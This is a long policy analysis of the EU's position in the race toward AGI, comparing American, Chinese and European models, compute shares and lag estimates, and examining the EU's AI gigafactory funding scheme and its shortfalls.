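# How the EU and its allies could stay ahead of China and Russia in AGI development

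## What does staying ahead in AGI mean, and what can the EU decide?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Leading American and Chinese companies say they aim to build it, and a growing number of governments treat who develops it first as a matter of national security. The European Union (EU) has no developer level with the best American ones, and the lead that democracies now hold over China is an American lead. Anything the EU does to keep China or Russia from developing AGI first therefore also affects how much it depends on the United States.

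### Terms and inputs

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a study from the research organisations RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, uses this definition of AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", which arguably includes physical labour. Some researchers use a narrower milestone, AI that does AI research better than most human experts. These milestones could be reached years apart, so people who agree on what current systems can do may still disagree on whether AGI has arrived. Negele and colleagues thought AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They reviewed sources only up to November 2025, and the field has advanced a long way since.

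Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, is easier to define than AGI. A country can be ahead or behind in frontier AI today, whatever AGI turns out to be.

Developers build such a system by training it, which means that computers adjust a very large number of numerical values, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well on its training data. Running the finished model on new questions is called inference. Both take compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights and run it. Nobody can recall those copies, whereas a provider can switch off an online service.

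AI progress comes from data, compute and algorithms. According to figures collected by Negele and colleagues, the data used to train frontier models has grown by a factor of 3.6 a year since 2020, and the compute by a factor of about 5. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Multiplying the compute and algorithm gains gives a 14-fold yearly increase, close to the 15-fold rise in "effective compute" that they report.

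Developing AGI takes chips, energy, money and researchers. One estimate puts the power needs of the world's AI data centres at 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity. Researchers are needed to find better algorithms and for the difficult work of managing very large training runs. Models also need chips and electricity after training. Recent models give better answers when they use more compute on a question, up to a point, so a state with a strong model but few data centres gets only part of the model's value.

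### Three aims in one phrase

"Staying ahead" can mean a collective lead, where the best systems belong to democracies, no matter which ones. It can mean European capability, where Europe can build frontier AI itself. Or it can mean guaranteed access, where no foreign government or company can suddenly cut Europe off from a frontier model.

American companies already give the EU and its allies a collective lead. This lead matters to Europe mainly for defence. Russia is fighting a land war on the continent with material support from China, and a Chinese lead in a technology with military uses would worsen Europe's position. But American leadership doesn't ensure that Europeans can use American models. According to *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, by the technology writer Caudron, Washington cut off European access to the newest models of the American developer Anthropic in June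 2026. The EU then got Anthropic's most powerful model three months late, a delay reported in the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

Officials in Brussels now treat capability and access as separate problems. In 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, asked more than 100 experts for advice. The Commission's summary, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), separates recommendations for building frontier models in Europe from those for securing access with trusted partners. The experts thought the next one to two years could be decisive. They also called models below the frontier an imperfect substitute for the best ones, which limits how far downloading open-weight models can solve Europe's access problem.

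The weight each aim deserves is disputed, mainly because of cost. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues, 2026) covers both but concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign systems, because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, a commentary from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), similarly argues that leading the race is unrealistic for the EU, so it should bargain for the economic and security benefits. Martens (2024) had already asked, in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?*, whether Europe had to chase the frontier at all, and Caudron now argues that Europe needs the most useful models more than the most powerful ones. The EU's special envoy for industrial AI still talks of catching up, and gave Europe 12 to 18 months to do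 it, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

A measure that serves one of these aims can damage the others. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules, known as the diffusion framework, that capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world and controlled access to the weights of closed models. The rules were meant to keep the strongest AI in the United States and close partner countries, and to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. That made sense for a collective lead. But the caps also covered about two thirds of the EU's member states, most of them NATO allies of the United States. Companies planning large data centres in those states could no longer count on getting the chips, which hurt both European capability and guaranteed access. ECFR noted that the EU's reaction was muted. President Trump later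 withdrew the rules.

### Why a lead might matter, and why it might not

The economic case is that AGI could remove a limit on growth, the number of people available to work. If machines could do all the work that people do, and do it more cheaply, a country could expand output by building more machines. Forecasts of the effect vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add a total of 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years. Others expect growth above 10 per cent a year, and at 10 per cent an economy would be about 2.6 times as large after ten years. If the second group is right, a country with AGI would outgrow its rivals within a decade or two. It could also decide who else can use its systems and on what terms, which Negele and colleagues describe as a world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers".

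AGI could strengthen a country's military by making the country richer, and also more directly. AI that plans, analyses intelligence and manages logistics would let an army direct large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons, or flood an enemy's sensors with decoys. Some strategists also expect automated research to produce new weapons faster than an opponent can adapt. They point to the Gulf War of 1991, when a technologically superior coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army with few losses. Critics answer that Iraq's army was also badly trained, badly led and isolated.

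The US and Chinese governments are already pursuing leadership in AI while the argument continues. The White House opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by saying that the US is in a race for global dominance in AI. China's government wants the country to be the world leader in AI by 2030, although its officials talk more about economic benefits than about winning a race.

The strongest reason a lead of only a few months could matter is that AI may speed up AI research. Negele and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate by Davidson and Houlden of a 40 per cent chance that automated research could compress three years of progress into four months. If this happened to a leader six months ahead of its rival, then four months later the leader would have made three years of progress, while the rival would still be two months short of the point where the leader's acceleration began. The gap would have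 grown from six months to 38, measured at the old pace. This assumes that nothing leaks and that the rival does not speed up in the meantime, and both assumptions are doubtful.

The main doubt is that abilities spread too fast for any of this to happen. If algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a follower who learns the new methods can match today's best model in two years with an eighth of the compute. Open-weight releases and theft both shorten the wait, and developers may not be able to protect their weights against a determined state. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding finds that, historically, a country's capacity to spread a general-purpose technology through its economy often decides who gains, and can matter more than having invented it. Weapons that gave one side a sudden, lasting advantage have also been rare.

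The value of a lead in AGI depends largely on whether AI speeds up its own development, and the evidence doesn't settle that yet. If progress continues at an ordinary pace, a rival six months behind will have today's systems in six months, and the country that uses them best will come out ahead. If progress accelerates sharply, being first could justify almost any expense. Reliable access to frontier models and enough data centres to run them would be useful to Europe in either case, while a very expensive attempt to reach the frontier first is worthwhile mainly if leads last. Leads may last even if methods and model weights cross borders within hours, because a rival can't acquire the chips and power stations needed to run the models at scale that quickly.

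### Who decides what in the EU

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and runs the common programmes. National ministers, meeting in the Council, and the European Parliament then adopt or reject the laws. The Commission can act faster when it only needs to spend existing money or coordinate. In July 2026 it adopted a plan for AI and cybersecurity, amid concern that the EU's access to frontier models depends entirely on foreign powers. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* lists nine measures, none of which needed new legislation. The EU's powers are weaker in industrial policy, where the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* allows it to "support, coordinate or supplement" what member states do but not to take their place. For example, the EU can help pay for a data centre but cannot order a government to build one.

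The EU sets the rules for export controls, and its member states apply them. Trade policy belongs to the EU alone, so there is one regulation and one list of dual-use goods, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the list includes electronics, computers and lasers, and exporters also need permission for unlisted items in certain cases, for instance when the buyer intends them for military use in a country under an arms embargo. National authorities apply the list and grant the licences, because Article 4 of the consolidated *Treaty on European Union* makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The basic licence, an individual authorisation, covers one exporter and one recipient outside the EU.

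This gives a few national governments great influence. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon and are needed to make nearly all advanced AI chips. When the US pressed for a ban on selling them to China, the decision fell to the Dutch government, which blocked the exports. Because each of the 27 member states runs its own licensing system, enforcement can also be uneven. Negele and colleagues cite the Pegasus affair, in which spyware tools received export licences despite a ban.

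Sanctions are part of foreign policy, where the member states must usually agree unanimously, so one government can block a new round or hold out for concessions.

Money is the remaining constraint. The EU sets its spending in seven-year budgets, which need the Parliament's consent and every government's agreement. The current one runs from 2021 to 2027. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in 2025 that when governments negotiated it, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that she now expected this within a year. A budget based on the earlier assumption has little to spare for very large data centres. The Commission's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion, but only €7 billion of that is new public funding. The rest has to come mostly from private investors and from money that governments had already set aside.

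### Going faster or slowing the rival

A lead is a span of time between two competitors, so it lengthens when the leader speeds up or the follower slows down.

Speeding up means adding compute, research and capital, and keeping researchers from leaving. It is expensive because the amount of capacity Europe needs keeps rising. Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity, and the strategy by Schnitzer and colleagues sets a goal of 15 per cent by 2030. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that the global total will keep climbing in the meantime. If it doubles, Europe will need six times its present capacity to reach that share. Speeding up can also make AI less safe, since developers in a hurry may cut short their testing.

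Slowing a rival means withholding chips and the machines that make them, guarding models and research against theft, and imposing sanctions. This costs governments less, but exporters lose sales, and it invites retaliation and gives the rival a reason to build its own supply. It also does little for two of Europe's aims. Holding China back by a year would lengthen the American lead, but it would not give any European company a frontier model or any European government a promise of access to one.

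Stanciuc reports that some of the people behind the Schnitzer strategy also want an alliance of willing member states to use Europe's existing supply-chain chokepoints for that purpose, above all ASML's machines. A smaller group would not have to seek unanimity among 27 governments, but it would still need the Netherlands, which issues the licences and would bear most of the economic cost.

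## Who is ahead today, and by how much?

American companies build the best AI systems. The best Chinese models trail them by roughly four to eight months on broad tests. The gap is smaller in some kinds of programming and larger in difficult cybersecurity work. European developers are behind the Chinese, and Russian developers are behind the Europeans.

The democracies' lead over China is entirely due to American models. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Google's Gemini models are a partial exception, because Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.

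### Models, compute, money and people

The table compares the United States, China and the EU. Most of its figures come from Negele and colleagues, who collected them from other datasets. The newest model counts come from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). A model is notable if it sets a record, is widely cited or used, or has historical importance.

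| | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, late 2026 | Closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Mistral Large 4 |
| Notable models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 (Europe without Google DeepMind) |
| Notable models, 2026 AI Index | 50 | 30 | no figure |
| AI supercomputer performance, 2025 | about 75% | 14% | nearly 5% |
| Workplace of top AI researchers, 2022 | more than half | 12% | 8% (continental Europe) |

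China doubled its number of notable models between the two counts, while the American total rose by a quarter.

The compute figures are the least reliable. The dataset behind them covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers and over-represents government machines, so the EU's true share could be well above or below 5 per cent. The ranking is more reliable, because it would change only if the EU's share relative to China's were wrong by a factor of almost three.

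American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion, according to Stanford. The only figure for the EU is older and narrower. EU AI start-ups received some $2 billion in the first half of 2024, about 6 per cent of the $35 billion or more that went into AI start-ups worldwide. Private investment figures also exclude state funding, which plays a larger part in China.

China's position in research is stronger than it looks in the table. Negele and colleagues also cite a count in which China has around 47 per cent of the world's top-tier AI researchers. That is compatible with the table's 12 per cent only if it includes many Chinese researchers who work abroad. China also leads in publications, with 41 per cent of top papers according to the Stanford report.

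Russia, which sanctions cut off from most advanced chips, is far behind. The US, China and the EU account for about 94 per cent of the measured compute, which leaves 6 per cent for Russia, the UK, Japan, the Gulf states and everyone else. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the French model Mistral Large 4 ranked best in those tests among models from outside the US and China, so any Russian model in the comparison did worse.

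### Europe's distance from the frontier

For their December 2025 study, Negele and colleagues read about 300 academic papers, government reports and industry analyses, mainly in English. They judged Europe's preparedness by how well its governments follow AI progress, how strong its competitive position is and how coherent its current plans are. They did not test any models.

By one estimate, European developers trail the American and Chinese leaders by 6 to 12 months. The estimate is based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the French company Mistral's then most advanced model, Magistral Medium, scored 75.3 per cent. DeepSeek V3.1 from China scored 85.1 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 88 per cent. Mistral's models also cost more to use than DeepSeek's.

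Epoch AI's index shows a similar gap for another Mistral model. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scores 134.9 points. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that level about eight months earlier, in September 2024, with 136.6 points. DeepSeek's R1 had passed it in January 2025.

Mistral has since released a much larger model, Large 4, with about a trillion parameters. It trained the model for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Negele and colleagues say a frontier training run uses hundreds of thousands of chips. Mistral's cluster was only a few per cent of the usual size by that standard, although its chips were of a recent generation.

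Mistral calls Large 4 the best open model built in the West, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. Independent results support this claim, but it excludes Chinese models. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored a preview of Large 4 at 38 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Open-weight models from four Chinese companies, Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, scored higher. The finished model scored 26 in November and came tenth of 23, as Maier (2026) notes in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. The score was lower because Artificial Analysis had changed its scale, and its *Mistral* page lists the preview at 25 on the new one.

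Maier also looks at Mistral's strongest result, a score of 82 per cent on a test in which a model must reproduce a real software vulnerability and then fix it. Mistral says no other model scored higher. But several leading American models score close to zero because they refuse the task, so the test partly measures what each company allows its model to do.

A rank doesn't translate directly into months, but Large 4 trails Chinese models that are themselves some months behind the American frontier. Europe's lag behind the US is therefore more likely to be in the upper half of the 6-to-12-month range, or slightly above it, than in the lower half. Its lag behind China is shorter, a difference the study obscures by giving one range for both. The EU is behind China at the frontier on every recent comparison cited here, and Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) concluded in October that the EU still lacks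 the chips, infrastructure and homegrown models to compete on equal terms.

### Why estimates of China's gap disagree

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding, which means building the visible parts of websites and apps. Until then, American policymakers had relied on estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

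A week later, two government bodies that test AI models, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published cybersecurity results for the same model. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also covers 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker wanted, while Kimi K3 did so for none. A country can be level in one skill and far behind in another, so the measured gap depends largely on which tests are chosen.

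Percentage gaps are also hard to interpret because they depend on how difficult the test is. The Stanford index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. Bloomberg's research arm put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On an easy test, every good model scores close to 100 per cent, so the gap nearly disappears. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97 per cent of the problems in one mathematics benchmark, against 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a set of hard cybersecurity tasks, the scores were 32 and 71 per cent.

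CAISI avoids much of this problem with a method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two, so hard tasks still separate models that look equal on easy ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This difference implies that GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

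CAISI estimates the lead in months by comparing these abilities over time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched models only two months old. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but its estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because CAISI fixed its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have trained on.

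Estimates of China's lag differ even when they use the same scores, because new models appear at irregular intervals and a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to handle this: compare the Chinese model with the nearest better American model, with the nearest worse one, or with a smooth trend line.

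How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on the comparison. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored higher (153.5), while GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier, scored lower (150.0). These comparisons put the gap at five months and eight months respectively. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best American model's 6.1-point lead on the day Kimi K2.6 was released equals about five months. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days later, the same calculation gave more than six and a half months. The margin of error on Kimi K2.6's score, from 148.4 to 159.3, is wider than any of these gaps in points.

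Averages over many models give a steadier estimate of the gap. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and nearly all leading American ones are closed, so the lag of open models behind closed ones is a fair proxy for the national gap. Epoch AI finds that this lag has averaged four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

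The newest evidence also points to a smaller gap. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in October, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). On another index, it matched an American closed model within 93 days. But *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. The Chinese lag has probably shrunk since 2025, though each new American release can restore part of it.

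### Turning a compute gap into months

Compute offers a way to estimate a lead without any tests. Suppose the compute that goes into frontier training grows by a factor of g a year, and a rival has only 1/r of the leader's compute. The rival then has as much as the leader had some time ago. Over L years the leader's compute grows by a factor of g to the power L, so the rival is behind by the L at which this factor equals r. In months, with ln as the natural logarithm:

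lag = 12 × ln r / ln g

If the rival has a quarter of the leader's compute (r = 4) and frontier compute grows fivefold a year (g = 5), the lag is about 10 months. If the rival then doubles its compute, r falls to 2 and the lag to about 5 months. Each doubling cuts the lag by about 5 months, however far behind the rival starts, but costs twice as much as the last. The rival must also match the leader's growth afterwards. If its compute grew only threefold a year while the leader's grew fivefold, it would fall almost 4 months further behind every year.

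Negele and colleagues give g = 5 as the recent trend but warn that growth could slow. If g fell to 3, a rival with a quarter of the leader's compute would be 15 months behind instead of 10, because the leader would have taken longer to quadruple its compute.

The formula doesn't account for improvements in algorithms. Replacing g with the growth of effective compute, about 15-fold a year, corrects for this if new methods reach the follower immediately. The table applies both versions of the formula to the national compute shares above.

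| Compute relative to the leader | Lag with g = 5 | Lag with g = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter (r = 4) | 10 months | 6 months |
| China against the US (r = 5.4) | 13 months | 7 months |
| EU against the US (r = 15) | 20 months | 12 months |

The last column is close to the test results for China and Europe. That fits the view that new methods spread quickly and chips do not, but part of the agreement may be luck. The compute data are poor, and a country's total compute is weak evidence of the size of its largest training run. American compute is divided among several competing companies, which use much of it to serve customers.

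The formula fits individual models less well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much training compute for GPT-5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2 Thinking, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Even with g = 15, that ratio implies a lag of 12 months. But when Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, it trailed the American frontier by only about seven months. Either the estimates are off or Moonshot got unusually good results from its chips. The formula also ignores differences in data and staff, the compute needed to run a model, and distillation, which lets a follower copy some of a stronger model's abilities by training on its outputs.

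### Models the public cannot see

Benchmarks mostly cover released models, but companies can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Epoch AI's data include one such case, a mathematics system that Google DeepMind had announced but not released. If American companies held their models back for five months and Chinese companies for one, a public gap of six months would mean a real gap of ten. If Chinese companies held theirs back longer than American ones, the real gap would be smaller than the public one. Unreleased models matter most if AI speeds up AI research, because a developer can use them to help build its next model long before outsiders can test them.

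The EU is badly placed to judge how far ahead the US and China are, so its governments depend heavily on foreign bodies to tell them. Negele and colleagues note that UK AISI has wide testing access to leading American models and started with £100 million (about €113 million). The EU's AI Office started with €46 million and has no mandate for defence or national security.

This is partly why the study's main proposal is an AGI Preparedness Report. The President of the European Commission would order it, following the model of the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Someone with political authority and technical credibility would lead a strong team and deliver it within months. The report would set out which AI capabilities Europe can buy from partners and which it must control itself, how its societies should prepare for rapid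 change, and what Europe should seek in international agreements on AGI. The leaders of the member states would then discuss it at a dedicated meeting.

Negele and colleagues prefer such a report to an immediate list of measures because Europe could make a serious mistake in either direction, by spending heavily too early or by failing to secure access to systems it needs. But a one-off report would date quickly. The European model the study based its comparison on was obsolete within a year, so the EU would also need a permanent team to test new models as they appear.

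## Can Europe buy enough computing power?

The EU's main attempt to close its compute gap is a plan for up to seven AI gigafactories, very large AI data centres that private consortia would build with EU and national public money. At the costs the EU itself assumes, the headline €30 billion would pay for about one gigawatt of capacity, less than 2 per cent of what the world's AI data centres may need by 2027. Governments have so far committed at most €2 billion of this. The full plan would more than double the EU's AI compute but is far too small to change who leads.

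### How the scheme works

The gigafactories build on 19 smaller AI factories, publicly funded centres attached to Europe's supercomputers. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy and run those supercomputers, is in charge of both. It measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. The strongest AI factory, the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s, while a gigafactory must eventually have at least 75,000.

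EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the scheme into two lots and two phases. The amounts in the table are for each project.

| | Lot 1, medium sites | Lot 2, large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips, phase 1 (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing, phase 2 | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
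| EU money, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

To take part, a member state must first sign a joint purchasing agreement and commit at least as much money as the EU contributes. Eighteen states had signed when the call opened, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The Netherlands, Belgium and Austria were among the nine that had not.

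Companies, investors and public bodies then form a consortium and submit a single bid for both phases, with full details for phase 1 and a roadmap for phase 2. Independent experts help score the bids on technical quality, likely impact, finances and the price per hour of computing, adjusted for chip performance. EuroHPC's governing board ranks the bids and offers contracts in that order, as far as the budget allows.

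A winning consortium has up to 18 months from signing to set up the site and pass a technical audit. The EU and the participating states start paying only after it passes. They buy computing time in instalments over five years, at a price the consortium fixed in its bid. Half of that time at medium sites, and 60 per cent at large ones, comes as managed platforms on which researchers can train and adapt models. The rest comes as ready-made AI services for public authorities and small companies. Phase 2 starts when more money is available, and the consortium then has another 12 months to expand the site.

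Buying in advance lowers the risk for investors, because they can count on some revenue before the site has any commercial customers. It also protects taxpayers, who pay nothing for a site that never opens. In guidance written before the call, EuroHPC JU planned to let consortia choose between advance purchase and an upfront public contribution to the equipment. The final call offers only advance purchase, so the consortium must first finance the whole site itself.

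### From 76 proposals to two deadlines

The Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025 as part of InvestAI. It originally planned to mobilise €20 billion for up to five sites, and the European Investment Bank later agreed to advise bidders and perhaps lend to them, as Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories* reported.

Companies responded enthusiastically at first, sending in 76 informal proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, with a combined investment of more than €230 billion, according to the trade publication Renewable Energy Industry. None of these proposals was binding, and most had to merge or drop out, as Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* noted. Merging proved difficult in Germany, where Deutsche Telekom, Ionos, SAP, Siemens and the Schwarz Group failed to agree on a joint proposal, according to heise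 online's *Billion-euro project for AI gigafactory of German tech companies failed for now*. By June 2026 only about ten groups were likely to bid. At least two of them were reconsidering, according to The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*.

The Commission delayed the formal call several times before opening it on 30 July 2026. By then, the planned €20 billion fund had shrunk to €5 billion from the EU and €5 billion from member states, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). This reduced the funding per site from €4 billion to about €1.4 billion.

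On 22 October the Commission moved the bidding deadline from 12 November to 3 December because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence of failure, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment. The next delay is more worrying because governments caused it. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budgets and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December and has now passed. If EuroHPC signs the first contracts in spring 2027, those sites must open by autumn 2028.

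Some of the contenders are publicly known. Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton have teamed up to bid for an AI gigafactory that would link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). In November the Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land at Móra la Nova for a bid due by 3 December (Segre, *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA*, 2026).

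### Money committed and money hoped for

The Commission presents the call as a €30 billion effort, but the parts of that sum differ greatly in how certain they are.

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU, phase 1 | €1 billion | available in the budget that ends in 2027 |
| Member states, phase 1 | at least €1 billion | some governments still had to commit their share in November |
| EU, phase 2 | up to €4 billion | depends on the 2028–2034 budget |
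| Member states, phase 2 | about €4 billion, to match the EU | indicative |
| Private investors | about €20 billion | expected |

So at most €2 billion, or 7 per cent of the total, is committed. Spain is an example of how little is committed for phase 2. Spain and Portugal have together committed €200 million for phase 1, exactly the national share that a large site needs, but Spain has secured only €50 million for phase 2, where the national share could reach €800 million. These figures come from Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026), which also reported in October that the two countries had not reached a deal on the gigafactory.

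The scheme comes close to requiring the €20 billion of private money. The EU may pay for computing time worth up to 17 per cent of what a site spends on computing equipment, and member states normally pay the same, which brings the total to as much as 34 per cent. Public buyers can therefore spend €10 billion only if the consortia buy at least €29.4 billion of equipment (10 ÷ 0.34). If private investors put in less, the public contribution also shrinks.

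The cap also makes the largest EU payments hard to get. To receive the full €1 billion, a large site would have to spend €5.9 billion on computing equipment alone. EuroHPC estimates the total investment in a gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more. A site that cost €5 billion could get at most €850 million from the EU, even if it spent the whole amount on computing equipment.

Private investors must raise more at the start than their headline share, because public payments begin only when a site opens and then arrive over five years. Investors therefore have to raise almost the full cost and wait to recover about a third of it. Most of that third depends on an EU budget that the member states and the Parliament have not yet agreed. A cautious bank would probably ignore phase 2 money when deciding how much to lend.

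### What €30 billion buys

Seven sites at €4–5 billion each would cost €28–35 billion and have at least 930 megawatts of power for computing (4 × 120 + 3 × 150). That is €30–38 billion per gigawatt, so €30 billion would buy between 0.8 and 1 gigawatt.

The minimum in chips is 600,000 H100 equivalents, 25 times what JUPITER has. The tender requires only 75,000 H100 equivalents at medium sites, whereas Stan (2026) wrote in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that each site would house at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips. Since a new chip counts as several H100s, a medium site could meet the requirement with far fewer than 75,000 chips.

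Europe's share of computing power also depends on how much the rest of the world builds. If AI data centres worldwide need 68 gigawatts by 2027, the seven gigafactories would account for 1.4 per cent of that. The 15 per cent share that Schnitzer and colleagues want for Europe would be about 10 gigawatts, even if global capacity stopped growing in 2027. If Europe keeps its current 5 per cent share, it would need almost 7 gigawatts more to reach that. At gigafactory prices, this would cost €200–260 billion, seven to nine times the cost of the present plan.

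Alphabet, Google's American parent company, reported capital spending of about $91 billion (€79 billion at $1.15 to the euro) for 2025, mostly on servers and data centres. The full €30 billion that Europe would spend over several years equals less than five months of Alphabet's spending, and the €2 billion that is committed equals nine days.

Newer American plans are even larger. SpaceX has pledged more than $74 billion (€64 billion) for two AI campuses, according to *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes* (Sean, 2026). The Arizona campus would have 6 gigawatts of power, more than six times as much as all seven gigafactories combined. The pledge comes to only about $12 billion per gigawatt, a third or less of the EU's estimate, so it probably leaves out most of the cost of the chips. If so, the real spending gap would be even larger.

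The delay between signing and opening makes the comparison worse. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a cluster big enough for the largest training runs at signing would have about an eleventh of the compute needed when it opened 18 months later. The gigafactories would be well below the level needed even at signing.

### Electricity, permits and scattered sites

High electricity prices are a weak reason not to build AI data centres in Europe. The Draghi report of 2024 found that EU companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, but the equipment in an AI data centre costs far more than the power it uses. Suppose a European site pays €50 more per megawatt-hour than an American competitor. A large site running at 150 megawatts all year uses about 1.3 million megawatt-hours, so it would pay an extra €66 million. Building the site costs €800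 million to €1 billion a year when spread over five years, so the more expensive electricity would add 7 or 8 per cent. That would hurt a company that sells computing time in competition with American sites.

Waiting for a grid connection can cost much more. In established data-centre hubs such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Dublin, a new connection can take most of a decade. A one-year wait for power at a fully equipped site would cost €800 million to €1 billion on the same five-year calculation, more than ten times the extra cost of European electricity.

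The 18-month limit forces consortia to choose places that already have power or will get it soon. Phase 1 is manageable because EuroHPC expects a large site to need only 20–50 megawatts at first. Phase 2 is harder because the same site needs at least 150 megawatts within a year of the new money arriving. Portugal is bidding with Sines, a deep-water port that has undersea cables and a good power supply. *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that the head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors' concern there was bureaucracy.

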